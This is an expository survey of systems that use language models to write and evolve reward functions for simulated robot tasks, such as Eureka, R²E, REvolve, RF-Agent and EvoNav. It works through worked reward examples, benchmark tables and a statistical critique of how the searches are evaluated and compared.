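*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Eureka, shows the code of one reward at each stage, which makes the loop easier to follow. Its first round works in nearly the same way as Eureka's. The task comes from Bi-DexHands, a simulated benchmark for two robot hands, which must grip a pot by its handles and lift it to a target position.

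In the table, h is the total distance in metres from the hands to their handles, g is the difference between the two hands' distances, and d is the distance from the pot to the target. v is the pot's speed (including rotation), and u is its upward speed. Each reward is the sum of its column.

| Purpose of the term | First draft | Second or third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands near the handles | exp(−h) | exp(−8h) | 1.2 exp(−6h) |
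| Pot near the target | 2 exp(−10d) | 2 exp(−5d) | 2 exp(−4d) |
| Pot rising, if over 0.1 m too low | none | 2u | 1.2 × u, with u capped at 1 |
| Pot still | 0.5 exp(−2v) | 1.5 exp(−4v) if d < 0.2 | 1.2 exp(−3v) if d < 0.25 |
| Hands equally close | none | 0.5 exp(−6g) | 0.6 exp(−5g) |

The first round of the search had a success rate of zero, even though the first draft looks sensible. This is probably because the agent loses reward when it starts to lift the pot. When both hands are on the handles and the pot is at rest 0.4 metres below the target, the reward per step is 1 + 0.04 + 0.5 = 1.54. If the pot starts to rise at 0.25 metres per second, the stillness bonus drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the total falls to 1.34. Holding the pot at the target would earn 3.5, but an agent that has never got there has not experienced that reward.

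When every fitness is zero, a search that mutates formulas at random has to wait for a lucky one, but the language model can still use the log. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose feedback follows Eureka's, includes the advice that goes with such a log. If a term's values hardly change during training, the learner cannot optimise the term as written, and a term much larger or smaller than the others may not help. The second warning would fit the example above, where the goal term is about 0.02 before weighting and the stillness term is 1.

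In the second and third rounds, R²E prompted the language model for a reward unlike the best ones so far. The resulting version gives a bonus for upward movement and rewards stillness only near the target. A pot 0.4 metres too low now earns 1.77 at rest and 2.27 while rising.

The new bonus has the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example. It rewards going up and has no penalty for coming down, so flinging the pot up and down fast enough could earn more than holding it at the target. In the fourth round, the model received a different prompt, with instructions to keep the logic and make the reward more stable. It capped the rewarded upward speed at 1 metre per second. Below the height where the bonus ends, the three terms for the pot now add up to at most 2.6 per step, while holding the pot still at the target earns 3.2. Chang and colleagues report that success rose sharply after this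 revision.

For the last version, the prompt supplied this reward and a second one as parents. The child combines the first parent's bonus for upward speed with the second parent's rule that closeness to the target counts fully only when the pot is high enough. It also inherited an "efficiency bonus", described in a code comment as discouraging unnecessary hand movement. But the bonus depends only on h, the distance to the handles, which another term already covers. Language models can therefore also produce bloat and give it a plausible description.

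Chang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration. It shows how revisions can repair a reward that scores zero, but a single run can't show that the search needed three different prompts.

### Eureka's results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot at once, and 20 two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. They compared Eureka's rewards with those provided by each benchmark, which the task designers had written by hand. Eureka's rewards matched or beat these on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, but this figure appears to include ties, since 24 of 29 is 83%. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

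Researchers had tuned the learner's settings to work with the hand-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka, however, had the advantage of up to 400 training runs to find each reward. The result therefore shows that this search can beat the rewards that come with a benchmark, but not how Eureka would compare with an expert who could also make 400 attempts.

The search improved on GPT-4's first drafts. Two rounds of Eureka beat 32 unrevised drafts, and the best reward kept improving over the five rounds. On a selection of two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the hand-written reward. This beat both the hand-written reward and ordinary Eureka on every task. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This is plausible, because Eureka's rewards mostly correlated only weakly with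 the hand-written ones, even though both use the same variables.

Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen in a simulated hand. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then continued training on the spinning sequence with the same reward. An agent trained only on the spinning sequence could not complete a single cycle, so success depended on the order of training as well as the reward.

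With any such result, the language model may have memorised a good reward. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for GPT-4, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when its training data ends. The argument is weaker for the models in the 2026 studies below, because by then the benchmarks and their hand-written rewards had been public for years.

### REvolve: islands and human judges

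Eureka revises only the best reward of each round and discards the other 15. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, argue that this is greedy search rather than evolution, because it keeps no population and has no crossover. The dispute is partly about terminology, since the natural evolution strategies that Ferreira and colleagues used also keep a single candidate. But there is also a practical risk that a reward with one excellent term and one terrible one may score badly, in which case Eureka loses the excellent term.

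REvolve divides its population of rewards into 13 groups, called islands. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 produces 16 new rewards. For each one, the search picks an island, with better odds for those with higher average fitness, and then picks parents from it, favouring the fitter ones. It asks GPT-4 either to change one term of a single parent or to combine the best terms of two, with equal probability. The new reward joins the island only if its fitness is at least the island's average. Occasionally, some rewards move to another island.

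Islands help keep a population varied because a good reward can't immediately take over all of it. But the search starts with only 16 rewards for 13 islands, so most islands begin with one member or none, and the first crossovers have few pairs to choose from.

REvolve's other change is to base fitness on human preferences instead of a hand-written function. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone who could write a good fitness function for a task such as driving could probably write a good reward too. This is reasonable for driving, where good behaviour is partly a matter of judgement. It doesn't apply to tasks like lifting a pot, where success is easy to measure but hard to learn from. REvolve shows people pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and asks which behaviour they prefer. In each generation, ten judges compared 20 pairs each. They also ticked boxes for what was good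 or bad, and this feedback went into GPT-4's next prompt.

The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns the comparisons into fitness scores. In its usual form, every player starts at the same rating and a player rated A expects to beat one rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

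Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with Eureka on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Both systems had a version with human feedback and an automatic version with a hand-written fitness function. At the end, new judges compared the best agent from each. These are the Elo ratings:

| Task | Eureka, automatic | Eureka, human feedback | REvolve, automatic | REvolve, human feedback |
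|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1411 | 1499 | 1529 | 1575 |
| Humanoid running | 1434 | 1557 | 1514 | 1586 |
| Opening a door | 1443 | 1522 | 1524 | 1594 |

Switching from Eureka to REvolve raised the rating by 76 points on average, about as much as the 80 points gained by switching from automatic to human feedback. On the usual scale, a 76-point lead means winning about 61% of comparisons. A human driver was rated 1586, just ahead of REvolve. The search ran with only two random seeds because one generation on the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

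Hazra and colleagues also tested crossover and mutation separately on a driving task. Crossover did better than mutation, and using both did better than either alone. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that crossover between programs is useful, but it comes from one task.

### R∗: structure first, then the numbers

A reward can fail because it has the wrong terms or because it has the right terms with the wrong weights. A search that judges both at once may discard a good new term because its first weight was poor. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R∗*, split the problem in two. (The name of their system, R∗, has nothing to do with the optimal reward r* of Singh and colleagues.)

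R∗ keeps a population of rewards made of separate modules. A language model mutates them, and crossover exchanges whole modules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, describe the crossover as working on abstract syntax trees, which represent code the way expression trees represent formulas. It is therefore close to subtree crossover in genetic programming, except that it moves complete, meaningful pieces.

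To set the numbers, R∗ asks the language model for several critics, which are small programs that compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Their votes become labels such as "A is better than B", and R∗ adjusts the reward's parameters to agree with the labels. A common way to do this assumes that the probability of preferring A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two stretches. Suppose the reward is w × (height gained) − 0.5 × (jerkiness). In stretch A, the pot rises 0.2 metres with a jerkiness of 1, and in B nothing happens. With w = 1, the totals are −0.3 and 0, and the formula gives A a probability of 43%. If the critics prefer A, the method raises w. At w = 5 the totals are 0.5 and 0, and the probability is 62%.

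This saves a great deal of training, because R∗ can compare many sets of weights on the same recorded behaviour, whereas AutoRL needed a complete training run to test each set. One language model wrote all the critics, however, so they may make the same mistakes. In a lay summary of *R∗*, Li and colleagues explain that they keep a label if at least three of five critics agree. This rule removes doubtful cases only if critics can also return a tie, because five votes between two options always give one option at least three.

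The same summary reports that agents learned faster and reached higher final success than with Eureka on eight manipulation tasks. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of module crossover from that of better parameters, because the method differs from Eureka in both.

### RF-Agent: a tree of revisions

Gao and colleagues organise the search as a tree. Each node holds a reward, the idea behind it, its fitness and its training log, and each branch is a revision. To decide which reward to revise next, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

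Q + λ × [ √(2 ln(N + 1)/n) + v ]

Here Q is the reward's value on a scale from 0 to 1, n and N are the numbers of visits to the child and its parent, and v is based on the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert agent. That estimate helps early on, when every fitness may be close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

A strong reward might have Q = 1 and 8 visits, and a weaker one Q = 0.6 and 2 visits, both with a parent that has 10 visits. When λ is 0.6, their scores, leaving out v, are 1.46 and 1.53, so the search explores the weaker one. When λ has fallen to 0.2, the scores are 1.15 and 0.91, and the search returns to the strong one. A reward's value also rises when one of its descendants does well, so a mediocre reward that Eureka would have dropped can stay in use if its revisions are promising.

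The search then prompts the language model to revise the reward in five ways: changing its terms, changing its weights, combining it with some of the best other rewards, reasoning about the series of revisions that led to it, or writing something different from existing rewards. The first two are mutation and the third is crossover, so RF-Agent differs from REvolve mostly in how it chooses parents.

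Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on seven IsaacGym tasks, with 80 candidates per method. With GPT-4o, the average human-normalised scores were 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, they were 1.70, 0.67 and 0.63. RF-Agent also did better than both on ten two-handed tasks, with GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates. On three of these tasks, Eureka and REvolve both reached less than half the success rate of the hand-written reward.

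Gao and colleagues tried replacing the rule for choosing nodes with simpler ones, including a greedy rule, and each greatly reduced performance on at least one of three tasks. Performance also fell when they replaced the five kinds of revision with a single general request.

### Keeping what worked

Eureka bases each round on the best reward of the round before, even if that reward is worse than an earlier one. Two later systems guard against this. One of them, MLREF by Liu and colleagues, keeps a pool of reward terms from round to round, each with a name and description, and builds every new reward as a weighted sum of terms from the pool. If all the new rewards do clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool.

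MLREF sets the weights of reward terms partly from the language model's judgement and partly from the correlation between each term and the agent's performance during training. This correlation is unreliable evidence that a term is useful, because many quantities rise as an agent improves whether or not rewarding them helped. Even so, across 17 tasks, MLREF outperformed its baselines by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

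R²E keeps complete rewards instead of terms. Its pool holds the five best found so far, and a new reward enters only by beating the worst of them. Each round produces 16 candidates. After the first round, the language model receives one of three roles, which are the prompts from the pot example:

- The Explorer prompt shows the best reward and one other from the pool, and asks for something that behaves differently.
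- The Guardian prompt shows only the best reward and asks for a more stable version with the same logic.
- The Evolver prompt shows the best reward and one other as parents. It asks for a child with at least one useful term from each and one to three small changes.

The Explorer gets 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round, then 8, then 4, then none. The other two roles share the rest equally.

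### The averages with and without one drawer

Chang and colleagues compared R²E with Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent on six IsaacGym tasks. All four methods used the language model Qwen3-Max, and REvolve again ran without human feedback. The human-normalised scores below come from the raw scores for each task in their table.

| Task | Eureka | REvolve, automatic | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
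| Ant (running) | 1.05 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Anymal (following a set speed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter (hovering) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| FrankaCabinet (opening a drawer) | 3.10 | 5.87 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Average as printed | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
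| Average recomputed | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| Average without FrankaCabinet | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

R²E has the best score on every task, but its large lead in the average comes mostly from the drawer. The hand-written reward scores only 0.123 on that task and the sparse reward scores zero, so R²E's perfect score of 1 becomes

(1 − 0) / (0.123 − 0) = 8.13

R²E leads Eureka by 1.03 in the full average, and the drawer supplies 0.84 of that. Without it, the lead is 0.23.

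R²E still succeeded on the drawer, where its agents scored 1.00, compared with 0.82 for RF-Agent's and 0.38 for Eureka's. But the normalised score depends on how badly the hand-written reward happened to do, and that reward's score had a standard deviation of 0.089 between runs. If it had scored one standard deviation higher, R²E's normalised score on the drawer would have been 4.7 instead of 8.1, even with the same agents.

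The printed average for REvolve is also lower than the average of the scores in its row, at 1.85 against 1.97. The same is true in Gao and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, where the printed average is 0.67 but the scores average about 1.06. Both discrepancies understate REvolve's performance.

R²E had the highest mean success rate on each of eight two-handed tasks. Chang and colleagues calculated the reported spread by retraining agents on the final reward with five random seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the whole search were run again.

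### Do the evolutionary operators matter?

REvolve has a population and crossover, and Eureka has neither. Two other research groups have compared their automatic versions with equal numbers of candidates. These are the averages without FrankaCabinet, recomputed from the published scores:

| Test | Eureka | REvolve, automatic | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 | not tested |
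| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 | not tested |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

REvolve was slightly ahead twice and slightly behind once. With 80 candidates and an automatic fitness, a population with crossover made little difference on these tasks. But REvolve did better on the drawer task in all three tests, so it may help most where good rewards are rare.

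R²E's ablations, which remove parts of the system to test their effect, give mixed support for the operators. Performance on Ant and ShadowHand fell when Chang and colleagues removed all three roles, and when they removed any one role and split its work between the other two. The drop without the Evolver is evidence for crossover, and the drop without the Guardian, which was substantial on ShadowHand, is evidence for careful mutation of the best reward, which Eureka also does. Removing all three roles mainly tests whether specialised prompts beat a general one.

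On AllegroHand, candidates from the Explorer averaged 4.9, those from the Evolver 17.7 and those from the Guardian 18.8. These averages are hard to compare because the schedule put most of the Explorer's candidates early, when there were fewer good rewards to start from.

The pool also mattered. Without it, each round saw only the best reward of the previous round, and the search became much less stable. But this removed both the memory of the best reward so far and the choice of a second parent. A pool of one would separate the two, since it keeps the best reward but offers no partner for crossover. The smallest pool that Chang and colleagues tried held three:

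| Size of pool | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.86 | 7.26 | 6.78 | 5.55 | 3.84 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| AllegroHand | 23.3 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Pen (removing a cap) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The differences between pools of three, five and eight could be luck, but the decline beyond eight appears on all four tasks. A pool of 16 accepts every reward from the first round, so the second parent is often poor. With that setting, R²E did worse than Eureka on Ant (3.84 against 6.59) and AllegroHand (18.2 against 19.2). These results favour keeping a few very good rewards over keeping variety for its own sake, at least in a search with only five rounds.

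R²E's lead over RF-Agent also depends on its schedule, which explores early and refines late. When each role instead had a fixed share of the candidates, R²E scored 6.58 on Ant, 0.82 on FrankaCabinet and 20.7 on AllegroHand, compared with RF-Agent's 6.72, 0.82 and 20.4. Without the schedule, the roles and the pool together therefore performed about as well as RF-Agent's tree search.

The choice of language model can matter as much as the search method. On ShadowHand, Eureka scored 0.16 with the small Qwen3-Coder-Flash, 4.93 with Qwen3-Max and 7.90 with GPT-5.4. R²E scored 0.56, 8.96 and 9.63 with the same models, so its lead over Eureka shrank from 4.0 with Qwen3-Max to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. On Ant, its lead was largest with the weakest model. Chang and colleagues also tried alternating between three newer models, which tend to approach reward design differently. The mixture did no better than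 the strongest of the three alone on both tasks tested.

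## The cost and noise of evaluating a reward

The outer loop learns how good a reward is only by training agents on it. The cost of a search is therefore

(candidate rewards) × (training runs per candidate) × (steps per run)

Runs on the same candidate differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so researchers usually report the number of runs as a number of seeds. The table shows how much computation each of three searches from earlier sections used for one task.

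| Search | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRL with SAC | 1,000 | 1 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| R²E | 80 | 1 | about 190 million | about 15 billion |
| Boxes, constant condition | 54,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 108 billion |

The table's figures for R²E are rough estimates. Chang and colleagues trained 80 agents in full, and the figures are calculated by assuming 3,000 epochs per agent and a simulator that runs 4,000 copies of the robot for 16 steps per epoch. An epoch is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy. The number of epochs comes from *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which trained each agent for 3,000 epochs on several of the same tasks.

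Boxes has the highest step total even though it is by far the smallest world and the total covers only one setting of the learner. But a step in Boxes moves an agent one cell and changes one entry in a table, whereas a step in a robot simulator requires a physics calculation. The number of steps is a poor guide to running time even among robot simulators. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, whose benchmark is called BIRD, gives running times for searches with 40 training runs each. On a set of assistive-robot tasks, a search took 800 million steps and about 7.5 hours on one graphics processor. On a set of humanoid tasks, a search took 40 million steps and about 24 hours on the same type of processor.

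Evaluating each candidate reward with several seeds multiplies the compute a search needs. With five seeds per candidate, R²E would need 400 training runs instead of 80. Most searches with neural-network agents therefore train one agent per candidate and rank each reward by a single score.

### The best of 80 scores

Two agents trained on the same reward can end up with very different scores, because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. Suppose a search tries 80 equally good rewards, trains one agent on each, and the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that any one score is more than 2.4σ above the average is only 0.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 80 is that high is

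1 − 0.9918⁸⁰ ≈ 0.48

On average the winner's score is about 2.4σ too high, although its reward is no better than the others. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.8σ for 16 to about 3.2σ for 1,000. The best score so far will therefore rise during a search even if the rewards are not improving.

The error can be larger than the differences between methods. When Chang and colleagues retrained agents on Eureka's final reward for ShadowHand, the scores had a mean of 4.93 and a standard deviation of 2.32. If 80 rewards all had that mean and spread and each was scored once, the highest score would average about 10.6. That is higher than the mean of 8.96 for R²E's reward, the best in the comparison.

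Training new agents on the winning reward removes this bias if their seeds were not used in the selection. R²E retrains on its winner with five seeds, and BIRD also retrains at the end of each search. In Boxes, the bias was already small because scores were averaged over 200 lifetimes. Averaging reduced the noise by a factor of √200, or about 14, so the best of 54,000 equally good rewards would score only about 0.3σ too high, where σ is the spread between single lifetimes.

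Huang and colleagues instead keep the agent with the highest score. This makes sense if the designer wants the agent itself, because an agent that was lucky in training keeps its skills, and testing it on new episodes is enough to correct its score. But its score is weaker evidence of how well the same reward would train another agent.

Retraining corrects the winner's score, but the search may still have picked the wrong reward. Suppose that the true fitness of the candidates varies with standard deviation τ, and that the search trains k agents on each of n candidates and compares the averages. The winner's true fitness will then exceed that of a typical candidate by an average of

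e(n) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/k)

Here e(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the mean; for example, e(80) = 2.4. The table shows the gain, in units of τ, for four ways of using 80 training runs.

| Use of 80 training runs | Noise equal to the true spread (σ = τ) | Noise twice the true spread (σ = 2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 rewards, 1 agent each | 1.72 | 1.09 |
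| 40 rewards, 2 agents each | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 16 rewards, 5 agents each | 1.61 | 1.32 |
| 8 rewards, 10 agents each | 1.36 | 1.20 |

One agent per reward is close to the best choice under moderate noise but the worst of the four under heavy noise. The formula treats candidates as independent draws, so it leaves out a further problem in evolutionary search, where a reward with a lucky score becomes a parent. R²E's pool, for example, keeps a reward until five others have scored higher, and the published procedure retrains agents only on the final winner.

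One compromise is to train one agent on each reward, then train more agents on only the highest-scoring rewards. In a search of 80 rewards, training five new agents on each of the top five adds 25 runs, or 31%. The winner of this second round is still chosen partly by luck, so an unbiased score requires training on that reward again with new seeds.

### Shorter training runs

The simplest way to save steps is to judge agents before they finish training. In the first round of their search, Huang and colleagues trained six agents for 500 epochs each, then continued only the best for another 2,500. This took 5,500 epochs, 69% fewer than the 18,000 needed to train all six in full.

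Short training runs favour rewards that produce fast early learning, which may not lead to the best final performance. Huang and colleagues print one training log for a robot hand turning an object, in which the score was 3.7 after 300 epochs, 12.0 after 600 and 21.6 at the end. In a comparison at 300 epochs, that reward would have lost to one whose agent had reached 5 and never improved afterwards.

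A search can also stop each run at a different time, depending on how the agent is doing under its own candidate reward. While developing a new search method, the BIRD team tested the same configuration with and without such early stopping on four manipulation tasks. Early stopping reduced the average search from 24.8 million steps to 10.7 million. The final success rate was 13 percentage points higher than the starting method's with early stopping and level with the starting method's without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and there were only three searches per task. These results show no sign of harm, but a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Early stopping is riskiest on tasks like Humanoid Standup, where agents may level off at a sitting height before learning to rise further.

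### EvoNav: from rules to full training

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards for a simulated robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people without bumping into anyone. A language model writes eight rewards as Python code and revises them after each round. *EvoNav* evaluates the rewards in three ways, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

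The first stage trains no agents. It uses 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten different paths for the robot. A fixed set of rules ranks the ten paths, putting success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The candidate reward also ranks them, by the total reward each path collects. The reward's score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the moments in each scenario and over all scenarios. For n paths without ties, the correlation is

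1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where each d is the difference between a path's two ranks. If a reward swaps the first two of four paths and agrees on the rest, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8. A round of these calculations takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

In the second stage, each reward trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. In the third, each trains a full-size policy for ten million steps. The last three columns of the table below give results for the setting where people may change direction unexpectedly.

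| Stage | Evaluations | Steps per evaluation | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | – | – | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After ranking recorded paths | 80 | 0 | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After training small policies | 128 | 8,000 | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| After training full policies | 24 | 10 million | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Full training for all 232 evaluations would take 2.3 billion steps, nearly ten times as many as EvoNav used. Zhao and colleagues also compared EvoNav with CARD, a system that writes one reward per round and skips training if the reward fails to rank stored successes above stored failures. EvoNav took 9.2 hours on a graphics processor, while CARD took 36. EvoNav used ten times as much text from the language model as CARD, but that text accounted for only $0.21 of EvoNav's total cost of $4.81. The success rate was 91.4% with CARD's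 reward and 86.7% with Eureka's. Eureka's reward did worse than the hand-written one.

Most of the improvement in success came from the small policies, which needed about a million steps in total. The full policies needed 240 million and raised success by only 0.3 percentage points, which is within the noise. They also reduced collisions but increased timeouts, so part of the last stage's effect was to make the robot more cautious. In Zhao and colleagues' pseudo-code, all eight rewards go through every stage, although they describe the early stages as filters that let a small subset through to full training. The method therefore saves training steps by revising rewards in the shorter early stages rather than by discarding the bad ones.

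Ranking recorded paths can mislead because a trained agent may do something that no recorded path contains. The careless progress bonus from the 9×9 grid would probably pass such a test, because a path that goes straight to the goal collects more of the bonus than one that ends in a collision halfway. But if none of the ten paths goes round in circles, the test can't show that circling earns the most reward.

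A screening test can also be too easy. In some experiments, the BIRD team checked before training that each reward scored an expert's recorded behaviour higher than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the team removed it. A strong language model seldom writes a reward that fails such a basic test, even when agents can't learn from that reward.

EvoNav relies on rewards keeping roughly the same order from one stage to the next. Zhao and colleagues propose to test this with rank correlations between stages, but they report only the distributions of performance at each stage, which look alike. Similar distributions don't show that the order is the same. For example, four rewards that score 90, 91, 92 and 93 in one stage and 93, 92, 91 and 90 in the next have identical distributions but opposite rankings. The direct test would be to run a sample of rewards through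 both kinds of training and compare their ranks.

### Starting from an agent that can already move

Eureka trains a new agent for every reward, so each one has to learn the basics again. Huang and colleagues developed ROSKA, a system that reuses the best agent so far. Copying it exactly can fail, because a network that has adapted fully to one reward may be slow to adapt to another. ROSKA therefore starts each new agent with a blend of old and random weights:

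starting weights = α × (weights of the best agent) + (1 − α) × (random weights)

To choose α, ROSKA tries 12 values for each reward, training an agent for 200 epochs with each value. It picks the values by Bayesian optimisation, the same general approach as AutoRL's bandit. The best of the 12 agents trains for another 300 epochs. At the end of the round, the best agent across all six rewards trains for 2,500 more epochs.

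The saving is smaller than one might expect. Over five rounds of six rewards, ROSKA used 80,300 epochs, against 90,000 for Eureka, a reduction of 11%. The search for α alone took

4 rounds × 6 rewards × 12 values × 200 epochs = 57,600 epochs

or 72% of ROSKA's total. With a fixed α, the same schedule would need only 27,500 epochs, less than a third of Eureka's cost. Huang and colleagues tested three fixed values, though they do not report what these runs cost:

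| Share of old weights | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Half | 11.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| All | 11.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by the search | 12.1 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

On ShadowHand, a plain copy gave most of the benefit. On Humanoid, a plain copy did worse than starting from scratch and had a standard deviation of 3.8, which suggests that some agents never adapted to their new reward. Half and half beat starting from scratch on all three tasks, so it may be a reasonable choice for a designer who can't run the search.

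Averaged over six tasks, ROSKA's human-normalised score was 95.3% higher than Eureka's. But an agent in Eureka's search trained for 3,000 epochs, while ROSKA's final agent could inherit weights from four earlier rounds of the same length, for up to 15,000 epochs in total. Some of ROSKA's lead may therefore come from longer training and not from better rewards. Training an agent for 15,000 epochs on Eureka's best reward would help to separate the two effects.

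As with the capture-the-flag agents, a reward selected this way may work poorly for training agents from scratch. BIRD tests reuse by starting agents from the best policy so far, without any random weights. This was one of 30 design choices the team added to existing methods, and it was not among the four that clearly helped.

### Sharing experience between rewards

*LaRes* (2025) saves steps in the simulator by letting agents learn from each other's experience. A language model writes a population of rewards, each with its own agent. As in LISR, all the agents share one store of past steps. When the language model revises a reward, the system recalculates that reward for the stored steps.

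If ten agents each need a million steps of experience, collecting it separately takes ten million steps. If they share their experience, one million could be enough. Sharing helps most when the simulator is slow or the experience comes from a real robot. It doesn't reduce the number of network updates, since every agent still has to learn from the data. The method also requires a learner that can use experience collected by other policies, so it works with SAC but not with standard PPO.

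*LaRes* uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent collects data next. In the usual form, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each agent's success rate, draws a random number from each distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one agent has succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 2. Starting from a uniform prior, the second agent gets the next turn about 18% of the time, so it still gets tested while the first collects most of the data.

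However, the store fills up with behaviour from the favoured reward's agent. If that agent pushes an object along a table, an agent trained on a reward for lifting has almost no examples of lifting to learn from, so it may do badly even if its reward is good. Changing a reward in the middle of training can also ruin an agent's performance, because its value estimates fit the old reward. *LaRes* therefore rescales revised rewards and limits how far the network's weights can move. It achieved better sample efficiency and final performance than strong baselines.

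### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

A language model can write 80 rewards without feedback. If the best of those is as good as the best from five evolutionary rounds of 16, evolution adds nothing. A fair test gives both methods the same number of training runs, since the best of a larger sample will usually be better even without evolution.

Two rounds of Eureka beat 32 unrevised drafts, but Ma and colleagues did not compare the full search of 80 candidates with 80 unrevised drafts.

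Chang and colleagues varied the length of R²E's search from one to seven rounds, and separately varied the number of candidates per round from 4 to 24. Below are both sets of results in order of the total number of candidates:

| Candidates | Arrangement | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 round of 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 5 rounds of 4 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 5 rounds of 8 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
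| 48 | 3 rounds of 16 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 5 rounds of 16 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |
| 112 | 7 rounds of 16 | 7.68 | 24.1 | 0.92 |
| 120 | 5 rounds of 24 | 7.98 | 24.4 | 0.95 |

More rounds and larger rounds both helped, but each also added candidates, so neither trend alone shows that feedback matters. Comparing rows with similar totals gives better evidence. Five rounds of 4 candidates did much better than one round of 16, and the four extra candidates are unlikely to explain the difference. Five rounds of 8 also beat three rounds of 16 on every task, with fewer candidates in total. Between the rows with 112 and 120 candidates, the number of rounds made little difference.

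The missing control would generate 80 candidate rewards in a single round with the same language model, then retrain the best one on five seeds. Repeating the whole search would also help, because the reported spread doesn't include variation between searches.

BIRD ran this control for Eureka on ten manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, dividing 80 candidates into rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 80. After the first 16 candidates, round size made no visible difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback appears to help when the budget is small and the task is hard.

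With all 80 candidates, the advantage disappeared. The success rate after a single round of 80 was one percentage point higher than after Eureka's usual five rounds of 16. On the three tasks that still had room for improvement, the single round's success rate was four points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +10. Ten rounds of 8 did about as well as the single round. Making the rounds smaller or larger as the search went on also made little difference.

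This is the most direct evidence against the value of repeated revision, but it has limits. Most of the tasks were close to their maximum score, and with only three harder tasks, a moderate benefit could go undetected. Each search's score was the best success rate of any agent at any checkpoint, without retraining. BIRD's main experiments use Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than the GPT-4 used for Eureka's original results. If Opus 5 also wrote the rewards in this test, its first drafts may have needed less revision.

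The result also covers only Eureka's greedy revisions, not every kind of evolution. In BIRD's main comparison, where most searches had 40 training runs, the automatic version of REvolve did best on three of four sets of tasks, which suggests that a population with crossover helps. But when BIRD added a population of 16 survivors or an island scheme to other methods, neither clearly helped, so REvolve's lead may depend on how its parts work together.

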